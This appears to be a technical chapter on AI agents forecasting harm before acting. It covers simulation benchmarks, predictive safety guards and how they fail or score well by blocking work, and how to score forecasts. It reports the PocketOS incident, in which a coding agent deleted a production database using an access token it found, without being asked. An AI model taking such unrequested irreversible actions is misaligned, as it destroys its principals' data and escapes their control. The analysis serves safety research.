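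Suppose an agent forecasts a probability p of 2 percent that an action will do harm, and waiting to find out loses d = 1 in value. If the agent can undo the action at a loss of R = 20, the expected loss from undoing it is only 0.4, so the agent should go ahead. If the action is irreversible, with a benefit of B and a possible loss of L, acting first is worth B − pL, and waiting is better when p(L − B) is more than d. With the same forecast, B = 10 and L = 10,000, waiting avoids an expected net loss of about 200 and loses only 1. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open its option value.

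An undo helps only if someone notices the harm in time. If the server kept deleted files for 48 hours and the agent deleted "old-runs" on the tenth, the reporting job would not fail until the first of the next month, when the files could no longer be recovered.

Asking a person is one way to wait for information, and often the only way to learn facts that no log records. The directory's owner, for example, knows about the monthly report. But people make mistakes, and an administrator who gets two hundred requests a day will probably approve most of them without reading them. The arithmetic for the less reliable simulation above also applies to a person who catches 90 percent of harmful requests. The agent can improve the person's odds of catching a harmful request by asking about the fact it couldn't check ("Does anything still read these tables?") instead of asking for general permission.

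### Nine models with an optional simulator

An agent that followed these rules would simulate only when the result could matter. Qian and colleagues (January 2026) tested whether nine vision-language models do this. At each turn, the model could take up to three actions in the real environment or try them in a simulator and see images of the result. The agent tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes, finding an object in a house, moving objects with a robot arm, and playing the box-pushing game Sokoban. The simulator for these tasks was an exact copy of the environment.

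Each model did the tasks in three modes. In one it didn't know about the simulator, in another it could choose whether to use it, and in the third its instructions required a simulation before every real action. The table gives average success rates, and the last column shows how often a model that had the choice used the simulator at all.

| Model | No simulator | Optional | Required | Episodes with a simulation when optional |
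|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | 99.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

Only the two GPT-5 models did better with the optional simulator, by one and two points, which could be chance. GPT-5 gained more in two of the games, where its success rate rose from 77 to 89 percent on the frozen lake and from 6 to 14 percent in Sokoban, but it did worse in navigation.

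The paper's summary says that some agents simulated in fewer than 1 percent of cases, that about 15 percent of rollouts were misused, and that performance fell by up to 5 percent. The first figure comes from a separate set of tasks, in which models answered questions about pictures and could use a video generator to simulate what would happen next. Five of the nine models used the generator for fewer than 1 percent of questions, and GPT-5 never used it. Accuracy on these questions hardly changed. Losses on the agent tasks were larger than the summary suggests, with Llama 4 Maverick's average falling by 8 points.

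The results for required simulation look worst, but the turn limit probably exaggerates the harm. Episodes could last at most 15 turns, and in the paper's algorithm each simulation uses one. In navigation, GPT-5-mini averaged 12.2 simulations and 13.5 turns per episode, which left it little more than one turn to move. Its success rate there fell from 66 to 21 percent.

Qian and colleagues trace the failures to three breakdowns in how the models used the simulator:

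- Choosing what to simulate. Models often tested only their first guess. On the server, this would mean simulating the deletion but never the reporting job.
- Interpreting the result. Vague requests produced ambiguous pictures, and the models misread them. A server agent could take the deletion command's empty output as proof that nothing broke.
- Acting on the result. Models kept replanning or repeated the same actions. A server agent might see the job fail in the copy and respond by simulating the deletion again.

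For the first breakdown, the researchers suggest simulating several competing hypotheses and comparing the results. Their explanations are less well supported than the success rates. They examined 60 cases by hand and had GPT-4o label the rest. GPT-4o's main label matched theirs in 82 percent of those 60 cases. They also found that episodes with more simulations succeeded less often, but this pattern would also appear if agents simulated more in hard episodes, even if every simulation helped.

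All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores say little about what current models would do with the same simulator.

### Later tests of selective simulation

Three later studies from 2026 taught or calibrated agents to decide when to rely on a world model. *When and How Much to Imagine* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues) used questions about space, such as what a room would look like after a turn to the left. *World Models Meet Language Models* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues) used questions about the outcomes of puzzles and real-world events, each based on a single starting image. Zhu and colleagues studied calls to software tools, using Qwen-AgentWorld to suggest changes to each call and predict their consequences. The table gives success rates in percent.

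| Study and task | Never use the world model | Always use it | Use it selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, spatial questions | 62.0 | 66.6 | 75.3 (upper limit) |
| Zhou and colleagues, puzzles | – | 68.6 | 72.3 |
| Zhou and colleagues, real-world events | – | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| Zhu and colleagues, tool calls by Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 50.8 | 91.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues, tool calls by Qwen3-8B | 74.0 | 50.7 | 92.0 |

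Yu and colleagues found that imagined views were unnecessary for 54 percent of questions and helpful for 14 percent, while using them every time took about 30 times as long. Their upper limit assumes perfect hindsight about when the views would help. To get closer to it, they trained a small model with a reward that resembles the calculation above. A correct answer adds 1, each imagined movement subtracts 0.1, and a wrong answer without a simulation subtracts 0.5. Without that last penalty, the model would learn to skip the simulation when it was likely to be wrong. In a test with a different answering model, the trained policy raised accuracy from 59.3 to 69.3 percent with about three simulations per question. A method that always simulates reached 66.7 percent with about twelve.

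Zhou and colleagues first confirmed the pattern from earlier work with Gemini 3 Flash, which often skipped the simulator when it was optional and didn't reliably benefit when it was required. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter model, which simulated in 42.5 percent of cases. Removing its ability to decide when to simulate lowered its score on the puzzles by 3.7 points. Removing its check on whether a simulated video was believable lowered the score by 7.0 points, so checking the simulations helped more than choosing when to run them.

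Zhu and colleagues let the agent accept a suggested change only if its predicted advantage exceeded the combined likely error of the world model and the estimate. This is the threshold rule with a safety margin. Accepting every change cut Llama's success on one benchmark from 69.1 to 22.5 percent. Accepting only changes with a positive predicted advantage brought its average over three benchmarks to 84.6 percent, and adding the margins raised it another 7 points. Setting these margins requires many similar cases with known outcomes, which are easy to collect for routine tool calls but hard for rare deletions.

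These results suggest that training or calibration can largely fix the failures in the January study, at least for small models on short tasks. They don't show how well the strongest current models would use a simulator. Zhu and colleagues report only one set of scores each for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

### The PocketOS deletion

According to the AI Incident Database, on April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car-rental companies. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it ran into credentials that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a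 storage disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single command in nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. But the volume held the live service's production data. The table lists this fact and three others that would have changed the decision.

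| Question | Answer on April 24 | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Which environment does the volume belong to? | Production | A read-only query for the volume's details |
| Can anyone undo the deletion? | Not through the API, the interface for programs | Railway's API guide |
| Would the backups survive? | Not the ordinary ones, which went with the volume | Railway's documentation on volumes |
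| How much can this token change? | Everything in the account | The token's settings |

The first check would have been enough. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* describes a query that returns the details of a volume in a specific environment, and warns that deletion is permanent. A simulation probably wouldn't have helped, because a simulator given the premise "this is a staging volume" would have predicted an empty staging disk. The threshold calculation also clearly favored checking first, because deleting the volume could at best have repaired a login in a test environment but risked a company's records, and the query would have taken seconds.

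The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what it had predicted. A language model can write a plausible reason for a mistake even if that reason played no part in it. Zhu and colleagues prove that ordinary records of an agent's behavior can't always show whether a bad outcome came from its world model or its decision rule. Here, the agent may have wrongly predicted that only staging was at risk, or made no prediction at all.

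Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but that the setup page didn't make the choice obvious. Both had an interest in who was blamed, but they agree that the token gave far more access than was needed to manage domain names, its purpose. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and Railway later recovered all the data.

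People make the same mistake, even though they act more slowly than agents. Eleven days earlier, a Railway customer with two volumes attached to one database tried to remove the spare with the same API command and instead deleted the one with the production data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the website.

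After the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) extended its undo period to deletions made through the API. Being able to undo an action can improve safety more than a better forecast. For example, if an action gains 10 when it succeeds and loses 10,000 when it fails, it is worth taking only if the risk of failure is below about 0.1 percent. If an undo limits the loss to 50, the action is worth taking at a risk of up to about 17 percent.

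In September 2026, Claude Code deleted a developer's working files, as described in the first section. This incident is less well documented than the PocketOS one, because TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* traces it to a Reddit post that its author has since deleted. Like the PocketOS agent, Claude Code was wrong about what it was deleting, but clearing files was part of its assigned work. The PocketOS agent used a single command that it couldn't try on a smaller scale first, whereas Claude Code was deleting many separate folders and could have removed one, looked at the original, and stopped.

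### A procedure for sorting actions

An agent can go through the following steps before any action that changes something outside its own workspace:

1. Identify the target. Use read-only commands to find out what each name, link or ID really refers to, and who owns it.
2. Check reversibility. Write down how to undo the action, what that costs and when the chance expires. If nobody has tested the undo, or the harm could appear after the deadline, treat the action as irreversible.
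3. Check reach. List the people and programs that the action could affect. Include what could happen if the first step got the target wrong, which depends on the agent's permissions.
4. Estimate uncertainty. Give the probability of harm as a range and compare its upper end with B/L.
5. If the upper end is too high, find out more. Look if the doubt is about the present state, simulate if it is about the effects, and ask if it is about what someone needs or wants. If the upper end is still too high after that, don't act without approval from someone who can judge the risk.

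The table applies these steps to five actions.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach | Main doubt | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a temporary file the agent just made | No, but the agent can make it again | The agent | None | Act |
| Compress "old-runs" | Yes, by unpacking it | Programs that read the files | Which programs those are | Read the job schedules, try it in a sandbox, then act and leave a note |
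| Delete "old-runs" | No | The owner and anyone who uses the data | Whether anyone still needs it | Ask the owner |
| Delete a Railway volume through the API, before the change | No | The company and its customers | Which environment it belongs to | Look it up, then ask |
| The same deletion after the change | Yes, for 48 hours | The same | The same | Look it up, then ask, because customers lose service until someone restores it |

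An agent can also act without simulating or asking first. The PocketOS agent had a written rule against irreversible commands that the user hadn't requested, although its wording covered only the version-control tool Git. For irreversible actions with wide effects, an engineer should therefore withhold permission or have a separate component check each action.

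## Blocking actions on the strength of a forecast

A predictive guard forecasts harm from a candidate action and can block the action before the agent carries it out. Many older guards are reactive, meaning they check only whether an action looks dangerous now. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a reactive guard can miss. An agent setting up a Python project finds the wrong version of Python on the computer and replaces it for the whole system. The change looks like a repair because the project now runs, but the package manager and other services depended on the old version, and recovery may require reinstalling the operating system.

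### How SafePred checks an action

SafePred guards agents that operate a computer through its screen. It works as follows:

1. Before the task starts, a language model extracts rules from safety documents and merges duplicates. It also adds a general rule that every action should serve the user's task. The results are the guard's written policies.
2. The agent proposes an action. The guard receives the action, a description of the screen, the task, the policies, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps.
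3. A language model serving as the world model makes two predictions. The short-term one describes what will change on the screen. The long-term one describes whether the action helps the task, obstructs later steps or does something irreversible.
4. The same model lists the policies that the action would violate, and a fixed rule turns this list into a risk score.
5. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent acts.
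6. If the score is above the threshold, the guard blocks the action. It sends back an explanation of the predicted violation and a safer alternative. The agent revises its plan and proposes a new action, which the guard checks from step 2. This repeats up to a fixed number of attempts.

The long-term prediction is a single judgment about the rest of the task. Chen and colleagues avoided rollouts because errors build up in them.

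In one test, an agent needed administrator rights and was about to type "password" as the password. The guard predicted that the made-up password could end up in scripts or logs, and blocked the action. The agent then waited at the prompt for a person to type the real password.

If the agent hadn't read the server's job schedule, a guard would probably let it delete "old-runs", even with a policy against deleting data that other programs use. The risk score reflects how serious the predicted violations are, not how likely a loss is, so an engineer can't use the previous section's method to derive the threshold from the benefit and the possible loss.

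### SafePred's results

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the agent and the newer Qwen3-Max as the guard on 100 desktop tasks from OS-Harm and 84 web tasks from WASP. All of the WASP tasks and some of the OS-Harm tasks contain planted text meant to divert the agent. The other OS-Harm tasks test whether the agent causes harm by itself. HarmonyGuard, in the table, is a reactive guard that also gives the agent feedback. All figures are percentages of tasks.

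| Guard | OS-Harm: policies followed | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: policies followed | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.1 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 95.0 | 16.0 | 77.4 | 54.8 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0 | 24.0 | 92.9 | 76.2 |
| SafePred | 99.0 | 35.0 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

SafePred improved both safety and task completion, which is unusual for a guard. Its advice probably explains much of the gain in completion. When the guards only had to label recorded WASP steps as safe or unsafe, SafePred was barely more accurate than HarmonyGuard, at 90.6 percent versus 89.5 percent.

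The evidence on delayed harm is weaker than it first appears. Chen and colleagues classify 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as having long-term risks and list a completion rate of 35 percent for them, but that is the rate for all 100 tasks. Their figures for the other 56 tasks imply that the guarded agent completed 11 of the 44, compared with 10 for the unguarded agent. The guarded agent followed the policies in all 44, and the unguarded agent in 41.

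The guard nearly doubled the number of tokens per task, from about 133,000 to 248,000, and tripled the running time. It also needs a capable predictor. With four weaker models as the guard, the completion rate on OS-Harm was 19 to 24 percent, about the same as with no guard. Some of these models flagged reasonable exploration as a serious risk.

### DreamGuard and JANUS

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to check every action without a noticeable delay. It stores the run so far as a fixed-size set of numbers and predicts how an action would change them, rather than writing out a forecast. It uses the prediction to compute one score for immediate danger and another for risk accumulated over several steps, then allows, holds or blocks the action. The designers set the thresholds using runs known to be safe, to limit how many of those would trigger a false alarm.

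DreamGuard's checks averaged 25 milliseconds, while SafePred's took between 7 and 19 seconds in the same tests. The prediction seems to contribute to DreamGuard's accuracy. On one benchmark, a version that scored the current situation instead of the predicted one caught about as many unsafe runs, but it raised false alarms on 25 percent of safe runs, compared with 10 percent for DreamGuard. DreamGuard's false alarm rate also varied by benchmark. It was 3.7 percent on the one that supplied its training data and 29.4 percent on another, AgentDojo. DreamGuard doesn't suggest a safer action, so a false alarm can end a harmless task.

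Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, train a single 8-billion-parameter model to forecast and to judge. It first writes a short summary of what the agent will probably do next and what will result. It then reads its own summary and labels the run safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe, and the guard blocks only on the last label. During training, each summary earns the reward

(1 − λ) × similarity + λ × usefulness

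Similarity measures how well the summary matches what really happened. Usefulness is mostly how often the model reaches the right label after reading the summary. If a summary closely resembles the real run but leaves out the one harmful step, the usefulness term lowers its reward.

Across four benchmarks, the average share of runs in which an attack succeeded or the agent did something unsafe fell from 39.7 percent without a guard to 7.1 percent with one. The agent completed 68 percent of 97 harmless tasks both with and without the guard. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.75 reduced the average on three of the benchmarks from 7.2 to 3.4 percent, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 46 percent.

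Xiong and colleagues also gave the judging step a true summary of what happened later. This lowered the failure rate only from 7.2 to 5.2 percent, so perfect forecasts would have prevented fewer than a third of the remaining failures. Removing forecasts from training raised the rate from 7.2 to 14.9 percent. They trained each version only once, so small differences between versions are uncertain.

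### Advice and blocking compared

A safety score for a whole system doesn't show whether its forecasts were right or whether they affected the agent's choices. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, recommends separating incorrect predictions from unsafe selection for this reason. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, did so in a study from November 2026. They first compared three conditions:

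- With no prediction, the agent acts on its own reasoning.
- In the advisory condition, the agent can ask a world model about an action and then decide for itself.
- In the blocking condition, a guard checks actions before they take effect. It sends risky ones back for revision and checks each revision, as SafePred does.

The same language model served as agent and predictor unless stated otherwise. The environment's ordinary permissions applied in all three conditions.

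The digital workflows come from HarnessAudit, a set of 210 tasks in fields such as finance and health care (Liu, Guo and colleagues, *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, 2026). The requests are harmless, but an agent carrying them out can pass on private information or open a record it has no permission to use. The household tasks come from *IS-Bench* (2025), a simulated home in which the agent's own actions can create hazards.

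The next table gives the results for digital workflows. Each cell shows the safety score and then the task completion score, both out of 100.

| Agent | No prediction | Advisory | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

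Blocking raised the safety score of all four agents. GPT-5.6-Terra gained 5.78 points on safety but lost 4.66 on completion. GLM-5.3-Flash gained 10.1 on safety and lost 8.4 on completion. Advice had mixed effects.

Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-27B with two other predictors and ran a new baseline without prediction each time. The three baselines were 76.8, 78.8 and 77.4, although the agent had not changed. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points from blocking is not much larger than that 2-point spread. With the other two predictors, blocking raised Qwen's safety score by 2.7 and 3.7 points, less than half the gain in the table.

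For the household tasks, the table shows the percentage of runs that completed the task, then the percentage that also passed every safety check.

| Agent | No prediction | Advisory | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.6 / 23.0 | 77.6 / 24.2 | 77.6 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 96.2 / 20.4 | 96.8 / 20.0 | 92.6 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 98.7 / 28.3 | 96.6 / 28.9 | 94.2 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 97.5 / 27.5 | 95.0 / 22.0 | 94.0 / 26.0 |

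Only Gemini became clearly safer with blocking. GPT-5.6-Terra's safe completions fell by 5.5 points in the advisory setting even though the model never consulted the predictor in these tasks, which suggests how noisy the results are. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts 161 scenarios in IS-Bench, so differences of a few points are hard to interpret.

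Blocking used about 850,000 tokens per digital task, 6.3 times as many as without prediction. It used about 141,000 per household task, 3.2 times as many. Each check repeats the history and policies, and each block leads to a new proposal and another check.

Advice often changed the agents' actions without making them safer. In digital workflows, agents consulted the predictor in 25 to 47 percent of runs and changed their next action after about nine in ten consultations. The recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe actions was between 0 and 20 percent, depending on the model. In other cases, agents used the forecast to confirm what they had already decided. One agent had drafted a compliance report and asked for a forecast because filing it was irreversible. The forecast gave a risk of zero, the agent filed the report, and the evaluator recorded a violation of an access rule.

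### Accurate forecasts that miss the risks

Zhao and colleagues then tested the forecasts separately. Seven models read the beginning of a recorded run and a candidate action, and predicted whether a given step would violate a safety rule. That step was the current action or a later one, up to five steps ahead in digital workflows and two in household tasks.

Several models had high accuracy but poor recall, meaning they missed many of the risky steps. This can happen because most steps are harmless, so a model that rarely predicts harm is usually right. The models also often failed to identify the violated rule. For several of them, recall fell noticeably after the first step while overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. However, the trained simulator Qwen-AgentWorld kept comparatively stable recall when it predicted later steps directly.

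Models do worse at longer horizons partly because, to predict whether the fifth step will break a rule, they have to predict what the agent will do in the meantime as well as how the environment will respond. The test also penalizes errors in timing. If a model forecasts that an agent will leak a file at the fourth step and the leak happens at the fifth, the forecast counts as wrong for both steps, although a guard could still have used the warning. The test is therefore stricter than many guards need, but neither this strictness nor the difficulty of predicting further ahead explains the risks missed at the first step.

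Giving a model the full policies for the task could improve recall and help it identify which rules were violated, even when overall accuracy was no higher. A guard's policies are therefore worth writing carefully, because better prediction can't make up for a missing rule.

### Altered forecasts and sandbox checks

In the third part of the study, the researchers altered the forecasts inside the blocking guard to test whether their content mattered. They removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text or filler, or garbled its key words. They also inverted the forecast, making risky actions look safe and safe ones look risky. Separately, they replaced the forecast with the observed result of running the action in a sandbox. The table shows some results for Qwen3.5-27B in digital workflows.

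| Feedback | Verdict on risk | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | From the forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated explanation | From the forecast | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted forecast | Opposite of the forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox result | From the observed effects | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains can persist when the forecasts are corrupted, so a gain doesn't prove that the agent used their content. That is right about the agent, but the second column doesn't establish the same for the guard. When the explanation was unrelated, the guard still had the original verdict on whether the action was risky and could still block it. The agent had lost only the reason for the block and the advice on what to do instead, which would explain why it completed fewer tasks. Gemini-3.7-Flash did depend on the explanation.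 Removing it, garbling it or replacing it with unrelated text lowered both safety and task completion.

The sandbox results also vary by model. With sandbox checks, Qwen's safety score was about the same as with ordinary forecasts, and violations still occurred later in its runs. Each check covers one action and only the rules that the evaluator can test. A sandbox can show that opening a customer's record does no immediate harm, but the agent may paste the contents into a message three steps later. Better information about the next action did help Gemini considerably. Sandbox checks raised its safety score from 69.5 to 82.4, compared with 72.2 for ordinary forecasts, and raised completion from 88.1 to 89.7.

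A guard can let a harmful action through even when the forecast identifies the hazard. In one simulated household run, an agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug near a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't allow it. When the agent proposed pouring again, the forecast still described the strip as live but put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The guard allowed the action, and the run failed its safety check. The predictor had identified the hazard both times, so a more accurate forecast would have helped only if it also changed the score.

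### How a guard can score well by stopping work

An inverted forecast makes the guard block harmless actions and allow harmful ones, yet the agent still scored 90.1 on safety because it did very little. HarnessAudit's safety score starts at the maximum and loses points for each violation, and Liu and colleagues found that violations increase with the number of actions. An agent that does nothing therefore gets the maximum score. With inverted forecasts, Gemini came close to doing nothing, scoring 100 on safety and 4.7 on completion.

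A guard that blocks every command on the server would protect all the colleague's tables but free no disk space. Stopping may be the right choice when an action could destroy data. But HarnessAudit's requests are harmless and have a permitted solution, so a low completion score means that the guard or the agent failed to find that solution.

Liu and colleagues deal with this by multiplying each task's safety score by a weighted average that gives 70 percent of the weight to completion and 30 percent to the validity of individual actions and stability when something goes wrong. A rough version of their method multiplies the average safety score by the average completion score.

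| Agent | No prediction | Blocking | Inverted forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64.2 | 70.1 | 12.3 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 61.2 | 63.7 | 4.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 55.2 | 57.6 | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 65.1 | 66.7 | – |

By this measure, blocking with normal forecasts helped every agent in the digital workflows. But every agent except Qwen gained only 1.5 to 2.4 points, which is little improvement for six times as many tokens. The product also gives a percentage point of safety about the same weight as a point of completion, which is wrong when one violation can destroy a company's records. An engineer should therefore look at the two scores separately, and could compare the guard with one that blocks the same share of actions at random.

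### Why guard designers report better results

The title of Zhao and colleagues' study is accurate, but their overall assessment is more pessimistic than their digital results, in which blocking raised every agent's safety score. The papers that introduced the three guards report much larger gains. The next table compares their tests with the result for GPT-5.6-Terra. Each study measures safety differently, so safety figures can be compared only within a row.

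| Test | Agent | Predictor | Safety, without and with the guard | Completion, without and with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, OS-Harm | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Max | 87.0, 99.0 | 22.0, 35.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, WASP | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Max | 54.8, 97.6 | 63.1, 97.6 |
| Xiong and colleagues, AgentDojo | Qwen3-32B | Specially trained 8B model | 83.4, 94.6 | 68.0, 68.0 |
| Lin and colleagues, live test | GPT-5.1 | Specially trained small network | 18.8, 72.9 | 94.2, 90.4 |
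| Zhao and colleagues, digital workflows | GPT-5.6-Terra | The same model | 72.5, 78.3 | 89.8, 85.2 |

The kind of harm probably matters most. In WASP, the planted text is meant to lead the agent away from its task, so a guard that keeps the agent on task improves both safety and completion. In HarnessAudit, an unsafe action is often a way of getting the work done, such as opening a record the agent has no permission to use. If a guard blocks that action, the agent has to find another way.

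SafePred's agent also had more room to improve with advice. GPT-4o completed only 22 percent of the OS-Harm tasks without help, and the advice on what to do instead came from a newer model. In most of Zhao and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the predictor was the same model as the agent and presumably made many of the same mistakes.

The choice of comparison affects the headline figures too. Xiong and colleagues report that their guard raised completion by 5.1 percentage points over the average of six other defenses, but completion didn't change compared with no guard. They measured completion on only one of their four benchmarks. On the other three, a guard that stopped every run immediately would have scored perfectly.

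Zhao and colleagues used general language models in a design based on SafePred. They didn't test guards with specially trained predictors, such as DreamGuard and JANUS, so their results provide little evidence about those guards.

Lin and colleagues tested SafePred on a more capable agent, GPT-5.1, in their live comparison. SafePred raised the number of unsafe cases that ended safely from 9 to 20 out of 48, but it lowered the number of harmless tasks completed from 49 to 35 out of 52. They were testing a competitor to their own guard, and they ran every guard as a simple check before each tool call, which may have left out some of SafePred's advice and replanning. Even so, the result is closer to Zhao and colleagues' findings than to those in the original SafePred paper, because an agent that already completes 94 percent of its harmless tasks has little room to improve with a guard's advice,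 and false alarms can stop it from completing many of those tasks.

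## Scoring forecasts and proving bounds on harm

An agent can get a high safety score by hardly working, so an engineer who wants to know how good its forecasts are has to score the forecasts themselves. This takes a written record from before the action. For the server agent's plan to compress "old-runs", the record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Candidate action | Compress every file in "old-runs" |
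| Time of forecast | March 10, 14:05, before the command runs |
| Event | At least one scheduled job that succeeded in March fails or produces no output |
| Deadline | April 2, 09:00 |
| Probability | 5 percent with compression, 1 percent without |
| Where to look | The scheduler's log and the folder of finished reports |
| What the agent knew | The directory listing, but not the job schedule |

A looser forecast, such as "this may affect other users", would be almost impossible to prove wrong. The record includes a probability without compression because jobs also fail for unrelated reasons, so a failure in April wouldn't by itself show that compression caused it. The procedure is:

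1. Write the forecast before deciding whether to act, and store it where the agent can't edit it.
2. Describe the event so precisely that two people checking separately would agree on whether it happened.
3. Set a deadline late enough for delayed harm to appear.
4. Give a probability for each option, including doing nothing.
5. At the deadline, have a person or a separate program look up the result. Enter 1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't, and "unknown" if nobody could tell.
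6. Score the forecast for the option the agent took, and mark the others as unresolved.

### The Brier score and calibration

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. If the agent gave a 5 percent chance that at least one job would fail and every job ran normally, it scores 0.05² = 0.0025. If a job failed, it scores 0.95² = 0.9025. One score means little, so an engineer averages the scores from many forecasts.

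Suppose three forecasters, A, B and C, assess the same 100 compressions, 10 of which break a job. B and C flag the same 20 as risky. Of those 20, 8 break a job, as do 2 of the other 80.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% for all 100 | 0.0900 |
| B | 40% for the risky 20, 2.5% for the other 80 | 0.0675 |
| C | 80% for the risky 20, 0% for the other 80 | 0.1000 |

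A and B are both perfectly calibrated, since events they forecast at 10, 40 or 2.5 percent happened at those rates. But A's forecasts don't help an engineer decide which directories to compress. C separates risky from safe compressions as well as B does, yet it scores worse than A because it is overconfident. The engineer could correct C by reading its 80 percent as 40 and its 0 percent as 2.5, but no such correction would make A's forecasts useful for this decision.

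If the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the average score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is lowest when q = p, so a forecaster can't improve its expected score by reporting something other than its real estimate. The second term depends only on the events, which makes scores from different sets of questions hard to compare. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites average scores of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model. If 2 percent of actions on a server do harm, a program that always states 2 percent scores 0.0196 without distinguishing harmful actions from harmless ones. Evaluators should therefore compare the agent's score with that of such a constant forecast on the same actions.

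The Brier score is also not very sensitive to errors in very small probabilities. An action that gains 10 but can lose 10,000 is worth taking only if the risk of the loss is below 0.1 percent. If the true risk is 1 percent, a forecaster that states just under 0.1 percent leads the agent to take the action when it shouldn't, but its average Brier score is only about 0.00008 worse than an accurate forecaster's. That difference reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 2,000 scored actions. With the logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability given to what happened, this takes about 1,100. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0 percent if the event occurs.

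Good calibration on average can hide poor calibration where it matters most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes a study of about a million resolved questions in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. An engineer should check an agent's calibration on irreversible actions separately from its calibration on the thousands of routine ones.

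### When harm is rare

Suppose 20 of an agent's 1,000 candidate actions are harmful. The table compares four forecasters that either warn about an action or stay silent.

| Forecaster | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Warnings that are right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warns | 0 | 0 | – | 98.0% |
| Catches 18, flags 5% of harmless actions | 18 | 49 | 27% | 94.9% |
| Catches all 20, flags 5% of harmless actions | 20 | 49 | 29% | 95.1% |
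| Catches 18, flags 1% of harmless actions | 18 | 10 | 64% | 98.8% |

The forecaster that never warns scores higher on accuracy than one that catches 90 percent of the harm. This is why Zhao and colleagues found high accuracy but poor recall in several models.

Only 18 of the second forecaster's 67 warnings are right. The warnings are still worth checking if a person can check each one in two minutes and a missed harmful action can destroy a month's data. But if harm were ten times rarer, only about one warning in 28 would be right, and the person would probably start dismissing them. Reducing false alarms helps much more here than catching the last two harmful actions, as the bottom two rows show.

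A pass from this forecaster doesn't guarantee that an action is safe either. Of the 933 actions it passes, 2 are harmful, so the remaining risk is 0.21 percent. That is still about twice the acceptable risk for the action that gains 10 and can lose 10,000.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Calculating these figures requires knowing which of the 1,000 actions were harmful. If a guard blocks all 67 flagged actions, its log contains only the 933 that went ahead. The engineer can count the 2 that did harm, but any number of the 67 blocked actions might have been harmful, so the guard's recall could be anywhere from 0 percent (0 of 2) to 97 percent (67 of 69).

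Retraining on the log makes the problem worse. Harm followed 0.21 percent of the recorded actions, so a model trained on them will underestimate the rate of harm from the agent's proposals by a factor of about nine. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that such errors in a model's feedback can persist through later updates.

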